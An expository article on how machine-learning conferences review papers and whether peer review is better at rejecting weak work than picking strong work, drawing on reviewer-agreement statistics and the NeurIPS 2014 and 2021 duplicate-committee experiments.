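# Why peer review is better at rejecting bad papers than at picking good ones, and what publication says about merit

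## How a conference decides, and the claim under test

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. In machine learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from data, the most prestigious publications are papers at three annual conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each now receives about 20,000 or more papers a year and rejects most of them. Acceptance helps authors find jobs and win promotion, so it matters whether the accepted papers are the better ones.

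Corinna Cortes, of Google Research, and Neil Lawrence, of the University of Cambridge, were the program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, in overall charge of choosing its papers. Seven years later they looked at what had become of the submissions and concluded, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), that the reviewing had been "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers". If so, that is a problem for a field that counts acceptances as a sign of merit.

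### From submission to decision

The three conferences choose papers in much the same way, so this section uses NeurIPS as the example. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS asks authors to submit a paper of at most nine pages, not counting references and appendices, with their names removed (NeurIPS, 2026). Review is double-blind, meaning that reviewers are not told who wrote a paper and authors are not told who reviewed it. Reviewers can still find out who wrote a paper, because authors may post it online under their own names and the organizers only ask reviewers not to look for it.

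Reviewers look through the submissions and bid on those they want to read, and OpenReview, the website that hosts the process, matches papers to reviewers. The NeurIPS chairs explained in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that they had given bids less weight that year because of collusion rings and fake reviewer accounts, and that the automatic matching had probably added noise. A paper usually gets three or four reviewers. NeurIPS assigned at least three in 2014, and ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews for 19,525 valid submissions, a little under four each.

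A reviewer writes an assessment and marks the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines define quality as technical soundness and support for the claims, and significance as whether other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them. The standards depend on the type of paper: a theory paper needs no experiments, while a paper reporting a negative result has to be surprising. The reviewer also gives an overall review score, which at NeurIPS now runs from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Scales change between conferences and years. In 2014 NeurIPS used 1 to 10, and a 6 meant a paper marginally above the threshold, whose rejection the reviewer would not much mind. In 2026 a 6 means a technically flawless paper with groundbreaking impact. Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, where a 3 means they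 did not carefully check the mathematics and other details.

Each paper also has an area chair, a senior reviewer who reads the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. The reviewers and area chair together make up the paper's committee. Since 2026 the area chair at NeurIPS has written a first assessment before the authors answer, listing the concerns that could change the outcome. The authors then send a reply, or rebuttal, of up to 10,000 characters per review. They can report new results in it but cannot revise the paper. The authors, reviewers and area chair discuss the paper, and then the reviewers and area chair continue without the authors. Reviewers can change their scores, though not always because they have changed their minds. The 2025 chairs noticed reviewers raising scores just to end the exchange with authors, then staying silent or critical in the private discussion.

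No formula turns scores into a decision. The handbook advises area chairs to weigh the comments and not focus too much on the numbers, though anyone who wants to overrule a unanimous set of reviewers has to justify it as thoroughly as in a full review. Senior area chairs, who each oversee about ten area chairs, then compare decisions across their group, and the program chairs make the final decision. In NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the organizers told area chairs that their judgment "largely determines our program". In 2025, area chairs won acceptance for papers that reviewers had marked down, and had highly rated ones rejected after finding serious problems that the reviewers had missed. The handbook also warns area chairs to expect numerous papers with no major flaw but no strong enthusiasm behind them.

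Most accepted papers become posters: an author stands beside a printed summary and talks to whoever stops. The committee marks some posters as spotlights and chooses a very small number of papers for orals, which are talks on stage. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, a community tally, lists 4,515 posters, 683 spotlights and 77 orals for NeurIPS 2025. All of them count as NeurIPS papers. The orals, roughly one submission in 280, are the closest the organizers come to naming the best work, so a doubt about whether committees can recognize good papers also applies to how they choose orals.

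### Why conferences, and how large they are

In most sciences, a conference talk previews work that is later published in a journal. Computer science conferences instead review and publish full papers, and the conference version is often the only one anybody cites. People usually explain this by speed. NeurIPS (2026) set its deadline for full papers at 6 May and promised decisions on 24 September, twenty weeks later, whereas journals have no common deadline and may ask for several rounds of revision. Acceptance also brings an audience. NeurIPS (2026) gave "increased visibility" as one reason for presenting 88 papers from three journals at its 2026 meeting, so even work that has already passed journal review gains from being shown there. This prestige reinforces itself, because authors send their best work where other good work has appeared. Cortes and Lawrence observed that publication in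 a "top-tier" conference had begun to count in companies' performance reviews.

Because papers share a common deadline, the organizers must find reviewers for all of them at once. NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and presented 414 of them. For 2025 it reported 21,575 valid submissions to the main track and 5,290 acceptances, a rate of 24.52%. The submissions were handled by 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs (about 13 papers each) and 199 senior area chairs. The chairs acknowledged that recruiting on this scale had brought in more first-time area chairs and made the process noisier. Weijie Su and Buxin Su, who oversee research integrity for ICML, wrote in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers had grown much more slowly than submissions.

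The numbers have kept rising. ICML (2026) reported 24,661 submissions and 6,552 acceptances, or 26.6%. In *NeurIPS 2026*, a report for the cloud company Nebius, Sokolov and Kogan (2026) counted 7,896 main-track papers at the conference, about 50% more than the year before. Their NeurIPS figure may be slightly off, since their ICML count is 200 lower than the organizers'.

A conference's acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted and who sent them, as well as on how strict the reviewers are. ICLR's official rate for 2026 was 27.4%, but that divides 5,355 acceptances by all valid submissions, including the 5,042 that authors withdrew. Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, the rate was 38.9%. When ICLR announced its submission rules for 2027, it disclosed that about a fifth of the 2026 papers had no author on the reviewing committee, and that even those that went to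 full review were accepted at about half the rate of the others. If a conference attracts more such papers, its acceptance rate will fall even if its standards stay the same.

How to read a rejection also depends on whether committees reject papers for lack of merit or lack of space. After complaints that papers of sufficient quality had been rejected for lack of space, the 2025 NeurIPS chairs replied that they had ended comfortably below the venue's capacity and that space had played a "negligible role". That rules out the venue's size as an explanation, but committees may still be keeping to a customary acceptance rate. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions in both 2014 and 2025, though it received thirteen times as many in 2025. A fixed standard would produce that result only if the share of good submissions had hardly changed. It seems likelier that committees partly adjust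 their standard to the acceptance rate they are used to.

### Three claims in one sentence

The 2021 conclusion could mean at least three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

One reading of the claim is that reviewers agree more on rejections than on acceptances. Testing this takes independent judgments of the same papers, ideally by two complete committees. Cortes and Lawrence arranged this in 2014, and the two committees reached opposite decisions on a quarter of the papers. But agreement also depends on the base rate, meaning how common each outcome is. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, the second would confirm about 75% of the first one's rejections and only 25% of its acceptances. They would seem three times as good at recognizing bad papers as good ones, without having read any. A gap between the two percentages is therefore evidence about reviewers'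 judgment only after subtracting the gap expected by chance.

The claim can also be read as a claim about prediction, that review scores forecast later influence among weak papers but not among strong ones. The published conclusion rests on this reading. Cortes and Lawrence found no detectable link between review scores and later citations among the accepted papers, and a weak link among the rejected papers they could trace. Testing the claim requires tracing rejected papers to other conferences and journals, where their titles may have changed. It also requires allowing for the fact that the scores helped decide which papers were accepted.

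Cortes and Lawrence did not test whether committees keep bad papers out, though that is probably what most people take from their work. They called a paper weak if it drew few citations, which can also happen to a sound paper on a neglected subject. Nor does a correlation among rejected papers show how many papers with false proofs or broken experiments were accepted. Measuring that requires papers whose faults are already known, for instance because a researcher planted them, and a record of whether the reviewers noticed.

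A committee can do well on one of these three and badly on another. Reviewers might agree firmly on rejecting an unfashionable line of work that later turns out to matter, which would be strong agreement with poor prediction. The NeurIPS handbook warns area chairs that unfashionable subjects often get unfair treatment. A committee might also catch every wrong proof and then choose among the sound papers more or less by taste. Its screening would be excellent, but agreement about what to accept would still be low.

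### Reliability, validity and what citations measure

Two terms from the theory of testing, reliability and validity, separate these questions. Reliability is how much different reviewers of the same paper agree. Validity is how well a judgment measures what it is meant to measure, such as a paper's correctness or its later influence. Cortes and Lawrence illustrate the difference with two committees that accept papers based on the number of references they list. The committees would agree almost perfectly, but their decisions would be worthless.

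The dependence runs in one direction. If two committees reach opposite decisions on a paper, at least one of them is wrong, so unreliable judgments cannot all be valid. Testing theory puts a number on this. Write a review score as $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is the part that reviewers of the paper share and $E$ is the part peculiar to one reviewer, unrelated both to $Q$ and to the outcome $C$ that one hopes to predict. The reliability $r$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from $Q$, and

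$$\mathrm{corr}(S, C) = \sqrt{r}\;\mathrm{corr}(Q, C).$$

No correlation exceeds 1, so a single score with a reliability of 0.5 cannot have a correlation above about 0.71 with anything. Low reliability therefore reduces the correlation found in any test of validity, and a weak correlation with later success may reflect noisy reviewers more than mistaken ones. But $Q$ is only whatever the reviewers have in common, which may be merit or a shared preference, such as a liking for long reference lists.

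Measuring validity also requires a standard to compare decisions against, and nobody has an agreed list of the papers a conference should have accepted. Researchers instead mostly use citations, the number of later papers that refer to a given one. Citation counts are public, they are available for thousands of papers, and they reflect the choices of many people who had no part in the original decision. Cortes and Lawrence allowed seven years, which is enough time for most papers to find their readers.

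Citation counts are still a rough measure of merit. Cortes and Lawrence point out that they miss adoption in industry, use in public policy and effects on public understanding. They also don't separate approval from criticism, or a paper that others build on from one that they mention in passing. Field size matters too, since a theorem in a field of fifty people cannot get as many citations as a popular dataset. The counts are also very uneven, with a few papers getting thousands and many getting a handful, so Cortes and Lawrence used $\log_{10}(1 + \text{citations})$. On that scale 9 citations score 1, 99 score 2 and 999 score 3, which keeps a single highly cited paper from dominating the result.

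Acceptance itself may also bring citations, because a NeurIPS paper gets an audience and a respected name on its first page that a rejected paper of equal merit lacks. A citation gap between accepted and rejected papers may therefore reflect both the committee's foresight and the attention that acceptance brings. Comparing papers within either group avoids most of this problem, but not all of it, since orals get more attention than posters.

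NeurIPS 2014 instructed its reviewers to rate potential impact in a separate question with two possible answers, independently of the quality score. The instructions gave the example of a paper that is technically strong but unlikely to prompt much further research. A conscientious reviewer could give such a paper a high score while expecting hardly anyone to cite it. If scores do not track citations, the reviewers may have misjudged the papers, or they may have rewarded a kind of merit that citations do not measure.

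## Do reviewers agree more on rejection than on acceptance?

Journals and research funders routinely ask several people to review the same work, so records of how much reviewers agree go back long before NeurIPS ran two committees side by side. Domenic Cicchetti (1993) reviewed many of these records in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, first published in 1991, and concluded that reviewers agree much more on what to reject than on what to accept.

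Cicchetti took the manuscripts that one reviewer wanted to accept and counted how many a second, independent reviewer also wanted to accept. He did the same for rejections. The journals gave reviewers more than two options, so he counted "accept" and "accept subject to revision" as acceptance, and "resubmit" and "reject" as rejection. This grouping matched decisions at the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, where the editor accepted 86% of manuscripts with two favorable recommendations and rejected 95% of those with two unfavorable ones.

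At four journals in psychology and medicine, agreement on acceptance ranged from 44% to 66%, and agreement on rejection from 70% to 78%. The pattern was similar for grant proposals. Cicchetti analyzed 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid state physics submitted to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US funder of basic research. Two groups of reviewers had rated each proposal, one recruited by the NSF and one by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. When one group gave a proposal a high average rating, the other did too 54% of the time. For low ratings, the figure was 76%.

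Cicchetti did not expect the pattern to hold everywhere. The journals were mostly general ones that rejected most of what they received, and their reviewers may have been looking for faults. He thought specialized fields, which tend to accept more papers, might show the reverse. His example was the physics journal *Physical Review*, which accepted between 73% and 81% of submissions from 1969 to 1986. He also knew of a 1977 study of American Heart Association grant proposals, which suggested that reviewers agreed most on the top-graded proposals and least on the lowest.

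### What chance alone would produce

The journal that published the review, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, printed replies from other researchers with it. One of them, Demorest, argued that the gap between 44% and 70% was about what one should expect from reviewers who were no better at judging weak papers than strong ones. Demorest worked with the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, where 1,319 manuscripts had two reviews each:

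| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 204 | 258 | 462 |
| First reviewer rejects | 258 | 599 | 857 |
| Total | 462 | 857 | 1,319 |

The order of the two reviews is arbitrary, so the table divides the 516 disagreements evenly between the two cells for split recommendations. On that count, each reviewer recommended accepting 462 of the 1,319 manuscripts, or 35%. By chance, a second reviewer would agree with 35% of the first reviewer's acceptances and 65% of the rejections. The second reviewers actually agreed with 204 of 462 acceptances (44%) and 599 of 857 rejections (70%). Agreement was therefore nine points above chance for acceptance but only five for rejection.

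Those two gains are not directly comparable either, because agreement on acceptance had 65 points of room above chance and agreement on rejection had 35. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which divides the gain by the room available:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. It is 0.14 for both acceptance, (0.44 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), and rejection, (0.70 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65).

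With two outcomes the values have to match. Every disagreement consists of one vote to accept and one vote to reject, so it counts once against agreement on each. Write $p$ for the share of recommendations to accept and $b$ for the share of manuscripts in each split cell. The second reviewer then confirms a fraction $1 - b/p$ of the first reviewer's acceptances, against a chance level of $p$, and

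$$\kappa_{\text{accept}} = \frac{(1 - b/p) - p}{1 - p} = 1 - \frac{b}{p(1-p)}.$$

Swapping acceptance and rejection replaces $p$ with $1-p$, which leaves the last expression unchanged. Demorest proved that the two values are also equal when the reviewers accept at different rates. The same holds for any two committees that can only accept or reject, including the 2014 NeurIPS committees.

The formula implies that the raw percentage agreement on rejection should exceed that on acceptance by $(1-2p)(1-\kappa)$. This gap disappears when reviewers accept half the papers and changes sign when they accept more than half. It also shrinks as reviewers agree more, so a large gap is, if anything, a sign of poor agreement. For the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, the formula gives the 26-point gap that Cicchetti found, compared with 30 points if reviewers had voted at random.

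Gerald Wasserman, a psychologist at Purdue University, made the same point about the grants in another reply. If reviewers had drawn their verdicts at random from a bucket of 52 white balls and 98 black ones, matching the numbers of high and low ratings, the gap would have been 30 points. The real gap was 22. Wasserman also worried about how readers would use Cicchetti's conclusion. If reviewers reliably kept money away from bad research, a funder could dismiss their disagreement about good research, since there is never enough money to fund all of it.

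The same problem affects two older experiments that Cicchetti cited. In 1982 Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology articles under invented names and obscure affiliations. Only three were recognized, and 16 of the 18 referees and editors recommended rejection. In 1970 Smigel and Ross gave eight previously rejected manuscripts to new reviewers, and both reviewers turned down seven of them. Cicchetti took these results to mean that reviewers agree more easily on rejection. But journals that reject most submissions will reject most of what they receive, good or bad, and neither experiment had a control group.

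If Demorest is right, a journal that accepts most papers should show the opposite pattern. Cicchetti had also predicted a reversal, though he attributed it to a difference in how reviewers behave. A later reply in the same debate, *Peer review* (1996), reported significantly more agreement on acceptance at a major chemistry journal that accepted over 70% of submissions. The reversal is even clearer in *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (Baethge, Franklin and Mertens, 2013), which studied 206 manuscripts at the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*. There, 81% of recommendations were to accept, nearly always after revision, and reviewers agreed on 84% of acceptances and 31% of rejections. The table below compares that journal with Cicchetti's figures.

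| | Recommendations to accept | Agreement on acceptance | Agreement on rejection | Kappa or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* | 35% | 44% | 70% | 0.14 |
| Unnamed medical specialty journal | 33% | 50% | 76% | 0.26 |
| *Developmental Review* | 35% | 52% | 74% | 0.27 |
| *American Psychologist* | 39% | 66% | 78% | 0.45 |
| NSF grant proposals | 35% | 54% | 76% | 0.32 |
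| *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International* | 81% | 84% | 31% | 0.16 |

The first and last rows have almost the same kappa but gaps in opposite directions. This doesn't show that German medical reviewers are especially good at spotting good papers.

Kappa is a better guide than AC1, a measure devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, to whether reviewers can tell papers apart. Baethge and colleagues preferred AC1, which gave 0.63, because they thought a kappa of 0.16 misleadingly low for reviewers who agreed in three out of four pairs of recommendations. The two statistics differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. With 81% of recommendations favorable, kappa puts it at about 70% and AC1 at about 30%, because Gwet argued that chance agreement between two outcomes should never exceed 50%. As a result, two reviewers who accepted 81% of papers at random would get an AC1 of about 0.56. AC1 may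 be enough for an editor who only wants to know whether a second reviewer is likely to object.

### When reviewers have more than two options

Cicchetti conceded that his critics were right when reviewers choose between only two outcomes, but he replied that reviewers usually choose among more than two, where the argument no longer applies. If one reviewer says "accept" and the other says "revise", the disagreement counts against agreement on acceptance but not against agreement on rejection.

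Reviewers can differ in how well they judge weak and strong papers, but a single accept-or-reject table cannot show this. For example, two reviewers might each rate a third of papers "reject", a third "revise" and a third "accept", always recognizing the bottom third but tossing a coin between the other two ratings. Kappa would be 1 for rejection. For acceptance it would be 0.25, because when one reviewer accepts a paper the other does so half the time, where chance would give a third. Merging "revise" with "reject", as Cicchetti did with "resubmit", makes kappa 0.25 for both outcomes, while merging it with "accept" makes it 1 for both. Merging also loses information. In another reply, the Harvard psychologist Robert Rosenthal calculated that the correlation between reviewers at the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* was 0.19 on the original four ratings and 0.15 after Cicchetti had reduced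 them to two.

Evidence from finer rating scales is mixed. Reviewers at *American Psychologist* used five ratings, and Demorest listed nearly equal kappas for "accept as is" (0.51) and outright rejection (0.52). Agreement was lowest on "accept with minor revisions" (0.21) and highest on "reject and recommend resubmission after revision" (0.62), which is hard to reconcile with any simple account of weak and strong papers. The sample was also small. The percentages fit a set of 87 manuscripts, which would mean that only 15 recommendations were for minor revisions.

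Cicchetti replied with data on 866 submissions to the medical specialty journal, rated on a six-step scale. Near misses got partial credit, so ratings one step apart counted as 0.8 of an agreement. Kappa was 0.44 for "reject", 0.29 and 0.27 for the top two ratings, and 0.33 for "accept" with revisions. It fell to 0.12 for "resubmit" and 0.08 for advice to try a specialty journal. This is better evidence than any of the raw percentages that reviewers agree more on rejection. Reviewers chose "reject" a third of the time and some form of acceptance another third, so the difference does not come from one verdict being much more common. Dividing acceptance into three grades probably lowered agreement on each, though the partial credit should have made up for some of that.

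Cicchetti also proposed that agreement is good enough to be useful when it is at least 70% before correcting for chance and kappa is at least 0.40. Only "reject" met both requirements at either journal. But the 70% requirement is easier to meet for a verdict that reviewers give often, because they agree on it more often by chance. At *American Psychologist*, half of all recommendations were to reject, and raw agreement on rejection was 76%. Resubmission had a higher kappa than rejection but failed because raw agreement was 69%.

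How much more reviewers agree on rejection than on acceptance also depends on which papers they see. Editors often reject hopeless submissions without sending them to reviewers, and Cicchetti calculated what would happen if these counted as papers that both reviewers had rejected. When he added 333 such manuscripts to 996 that the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* had sent to reviewers, agreement on rejection rose from 73% to 82% and kappa from 0.24 to 0.34, while agreement on acceptance stayed at 51%. A journal or conference that sends its weakest submissions to reviewers will therefore appear to have more reliable reviewing than one that screens them out first, even if its reviewers are no better at judging papers.

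### How reliable one reviewer is

Kappa measures agreement on categories, so for numerical scores researchers more often use the intraclass correlation, which estimates the reliability of a single reviewer's score. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean intraclass correlation of 0.34, and a mean kappa of 0.17 in the studies that used categories. In testing theory, a score's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so the correlation between one reviewer's score and a paper's later success can be at most 0.58.

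The true average is probably lower. Larger studies found less agreement, which Bornmann and colleagues attributed to publication bias, because small studies get published if they find high agreement but studies that find low agreement need a large sample. When they weighted studies by size alone, the mean reliability fell to 0.23. They found no sign that agreement differs between disciplines, including between the natural and social sciences, or that hiding the authors' names affects it.

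Individual journals fit this picture. Agreement was 0.45 at *American Psychologist*, based on 159 manuscripts. At the two unnamed journals that Baethge and colleagues used for comparison, it was 0.37 on 116 manuscripts and 0.10 on 179. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (Kravitz, Franks and colleagues, 2010) found a kappa of 0.11 on whether to reject, across 2,264 manuscripts at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. Some reviewers there were consistently harsher than others, and recommendations depended somewhat more on the reviewer than on the manuscript. The intraclass correlation was 0.23 for one reviewer's recommendations on different manuscripts and 0.17 for different reviewers' recommendations on the same manuscript.

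Editors gave these recommendations considerable weight anyway. Kravitz and colleagues found that editors overruled reviewers 12% of the time when all of them recommended rejection and 20% of the time when none did. At the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, the corresponding figures were 5% and 14%. Cicchetti interpreted this as editors placing more trust in agreement on rejection. The difference may also arise because a favorable recommendation is often only an invitation to revise, which authors can still fail to do.

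Grant reviewers are about as reliable as journal reviewers. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer in 2,076 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and 0.37 in 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Averaging several reviewers helps. If one reviewer has reliability $r$, the mean of $n$ reviewers has reliability

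$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r},$$

which gives 0.61 for three NIH reviewers. The newest large study is Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, with 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Their average intraclass correlations were between 0.50 and 0.65. That looks like a big improvement, but there were 4.7 reviews per application, and if the figures describe the mean of such a group, they correspond to only about 0.17 to 0.28 for one reviewer. Unlike at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, stable habits of individual reviewers explained little of the disagreement, about 3% of its variation. Far more of it depended on the application.

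Researchers can also look for the asymmetry in numerical scores, without sorting papers into accepts and rejects. Erosheva and colleagues ranked the grant applications by average score and recalculated reliability using only the top or bottom part of the list. The estimate stayed at or near zero until they had included about the top 70% of applications, but it began to rise once they had included the bottom 40% to 45%. Most of the measurable agreement therefore came from telling the weakest applications apart from the rest and from one another.

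The estimate can be zero even if reviewers were not guessing, because applications within a narrow band of quality differ so little that the same amount of disagreement hides the differences. This weakening of a correlation within a selected group is called range restriction. Erosheva and colleagues raised it because a study of 25 proposals that the NIH had already funded had found no agreement, and other writers had cited that study as proof that peer review was arbitrary. Ranking applications by the scores being studied makes the problem worse. If the scores followed a bell curve, the estimate would drop to zero for roughly both the top half and the bottom half. It actually dropped to zero for about the top 70% and the bottom 45%, which does point to weaker agreement among strong applications. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since reviewers gave the best possible score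 freely but were reluctant to give the worst, and the scores cannot separate two applications that both get the top mark.

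## The same papers judged by two committees

A conference decision draws on several reviews and a discussion, so it could be more consistent than the individual reviews. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two independent committees judge the same papers.

### NeurIPS 2014

Cortes and Lawrence picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers into two committees at random and divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had experts in every subject. Each committee judged every selected paper separately. Authors answered the two sets of reviews separately, and the conference took any paper that either committee accepted. Four papers dropped out, which left 166.

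Before the results came out, Cortes guessed that the committees would reach opposite decisions on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. The median forecast on SciCast, a public prediction site, was about 30%. The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%.

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
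| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

If two committees had each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of them. The real committees therefore did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Most of the public reaction was to a different figure. The committees agreed on accepting only 22 papers, out of the 43 that Committee 1 accepted and the 44 that Committee 2 accepted. If NeurIPS had repeated its reviewing with other people, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. This sounds much worse than 25.9%, but both figures describe the same 43 split decisions, which were about a quarter of all the papers and about as many as each committee accepted.

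The "half" is also quite uncertain, because it comes from fewer than 50 accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimated accept precision, the share of papers accepted by one committee that another would also accept, at between 38% and 64%. A rerun might therefore have replaced anywhere from just over a third of the program to well over half. Reject precision, the same measure for rejections, was 82%, give or take 5 points. That estimate is less uncertain because the committees rejected nearly three times as many papers as they accepted.

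Reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates, but area chairs did. The committees accepted 25.6% of the duplicated papers, compared with 23.1% of the others. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, though Cortes and Lawrence could not rule out that area chairs had been slightly more lenient with papers they knew were duplicates.

The committees also agreed more about some qualities than others. *The NeurIPS Experiment*, Lawrence's notes for a 2022 talk, gives the correlation between the two committees' average scores for the same paper as 0.54 for the overall score but only 0.27 for potential impact. Part of the difference arises because the impact question had only two possible answers, while the overall score had ten. Still, the impact question was meant to pick out unusually important papers, and the committees agreed little on which those were.

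### NeurIPS 2021

In 2021 NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions, more than five times as many as in the year of the first experiment, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become more random as the conference grew. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the four program chairs repeated the experiment to check.

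They chose 10% of the submissions at random, recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers for each, then divided them at random between two copies of the paper. The two area chairs reported to different senior area chairs. This time nobody on the committees knew about the experiment, and the duplicates carried identification numbers recycled from abandoned submissions so they would not stand out. Authors learned of the experiment just before they received their reviews, and the program chairs asked them to keep it confidential. The analysis covers the 882 duplicated papers still under review at that point.

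| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects | Authors withdrew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 | 0 | 206 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 462 | 0 | 558 |
| Authors withdrew | 0 | 0 | 118 | 118 |
| Total | 195 | 569 | 118 | 882 |

The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate, 22.7%, would have disagreed on 35.1%. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted, but accepted only 14.9% of the papers the other rejected.

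The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw their reviews and 0.586 at the end of the review process. The rebuttals and discussions in between barely increased the committees' agreement on scores.

### Subtracting chance

In both years, the committees confirmed a larger share of each other's rejections than of each other's acceptances, but random committees would have shown an even larger gap, so the gap isn't strong evidence that reviewers are better at rejecting than at accepting. In 2021 one committee confirmed 85% of the other's rejections and 49% of its acceptances, a gap of 36 points. At an acceptance rate of 22.7%, random committees would have confirmed 77% of rejections and 23% of acceptances, a gap of 55 points. In 2014 the gap was 32 points, against 48 by chance.

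Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.33 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021. In 2021, it was 0.35 for both acceptances, (0.494 − 0.227)/(1 − 0.227), and rejections, (0.851 − 0.773)/(1 − 0.773). The two values always match when committees can only accept or reject, so the experiments neither support nor refute the idea that committees are better at rejecting.

The experiments do measure how reliable decisions are overall. A kappa of about a third is roughly twice the average of 0.17 that Bornmann and colleagues found for pairs of individual journal reviewers, as expected when several people contribute to each decision. Lorig (2026) called a process like this "closer to a noisy lottery than to a measurement" in *Publishing Without Journals*, an essay that proposes replacing journals with an open archive. That description is fair, since the kappa is only about a third of the way from chance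 to perfect agreement.

Beygelzimer and colleagues report kappa under the name "relative improvement over the random baseline", and give it as 35% for 2021 and 31% for 2014. Their 2014 figure is slightly below the kappa of 0.33 only because they rounded the acceptance rate to 25%, when the two committees had accepted just over 26%.

They found no sign that reviewing had become noisier as the conference grew. But with 166 papers, the 2014 kappa could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.16 to 0.50, and even the 2021 kappa could have been anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.42. These ranges are too wide to detect a moderate decline in agreement over those seven years.

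### Moving the cutoff

Area chairs in 2021 also recorded whether they would mind if their recommendation moved up or down a step, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could work out how consistent a stricter or more lenient conference would have been. They considered three alternatives: accepting only the papers recommended for orals and spotlights, dropping the posters area chairs had marked as expendable, or adding the rejected papers area chairs had marked as acceptable. The table shows the share of one committee's decisions that the other would have confirmed in each case, with the share expected by chance in brackets.

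| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Acceptances confirmed | Rejections confirmed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 11% (3%) | 97% (97%) | 0.08 |
| Without the expendable posters | 16.0% | 37% (16%) | 88% (84%) | 0.25 |
| Actual recommendations | 22.7% | 49% (23%) | 85% (77%) | 0.35 |
| With the acceptable rejections | 34.4% | 57% (34%) | 78% (66%) | 0.35 |

The same reviewers reading the same papers can look almost infallible or fairly poor at rejecting, depending on the conference's cutoff for acceptance. With the strictest cutoff, a second committee confirms 97% of rejections, but choosing papers at random would give the same rate.

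Kappa, which corrects for this, also falls as the conference becomes stricter. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a much more selective NeurIPS would be more arbitrary, while a more lenient one would be about as arbitrary as the real one. The exact numbers are slightly uncertain because some area chairs changed a decision without updating the mark beside it. Nine duplicated papers were recorded as rejections that could be "bumped down", even though a rejected paper can't be moved any lower.

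### Orals and spotlights

The committees agreed least about the top papers. One recommended 29 papers for orals or spotlights and the other recommended 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. On average, 88.8% of one committee's choices were missing from the other's. Random lists of those lengths would share about one paper on average, and three or more about one time in twenty, so this is weak evidence that the committees did better than chance. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the chairs' first report, put the improvement over chance at 3%, but the published counts support the later figure of 8%.

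Some of this would happen even if reviewers judged excellent papers as reliably as ordinary ones. Very few papers lie above a cutoff at the top 3%, and many lie just below it, so modest noise can lift some of that larger group over the line and push some of the best papers under it. Suppose the two committees' opinions follow a bell curve and correlate equally well at every level of quality. A correlation of about 0.56, close to that between the actual scores, reproduces the 203 splits. With that correlation, the two lists of orals and spotlights would be expected to share about six papers. They shared three, and a shortfall of that size would happen by chance about one time in eight.

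The highlighted papers give better evidence of a real problem. Together the committees made 54 recommendations for an oral or spotlight, and the other committee accepted the paper in any form in only 28 of those cases (52%), compared with 49% for posters. If committees had given orals and spotlights to the papers they thought most clearly deserved acceptance, then under the bell-curve model the other committee would have accepted nearly three-quarters of them. The other committee accepted all six papers recommended for orals, though as posters, and rejected 26 of the 48 recommended for spotlights.

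So in 2021, a committee's choice of a paper for an oral or spotlight was almost no guide to whether a second committee would have accepted it. The most likely reason is that committees choose orals and spotlights by different criteria from those they use for acceptance, and a paper that would make a talk with broad appeal isn't necessarily the one with the fewest weaknesses. Beygelzimer and colleagues pointed out that area chairs, senior area chairs and program chairs also considered factors such as how many people would be interested, which may be more subjective than scoring a paper.

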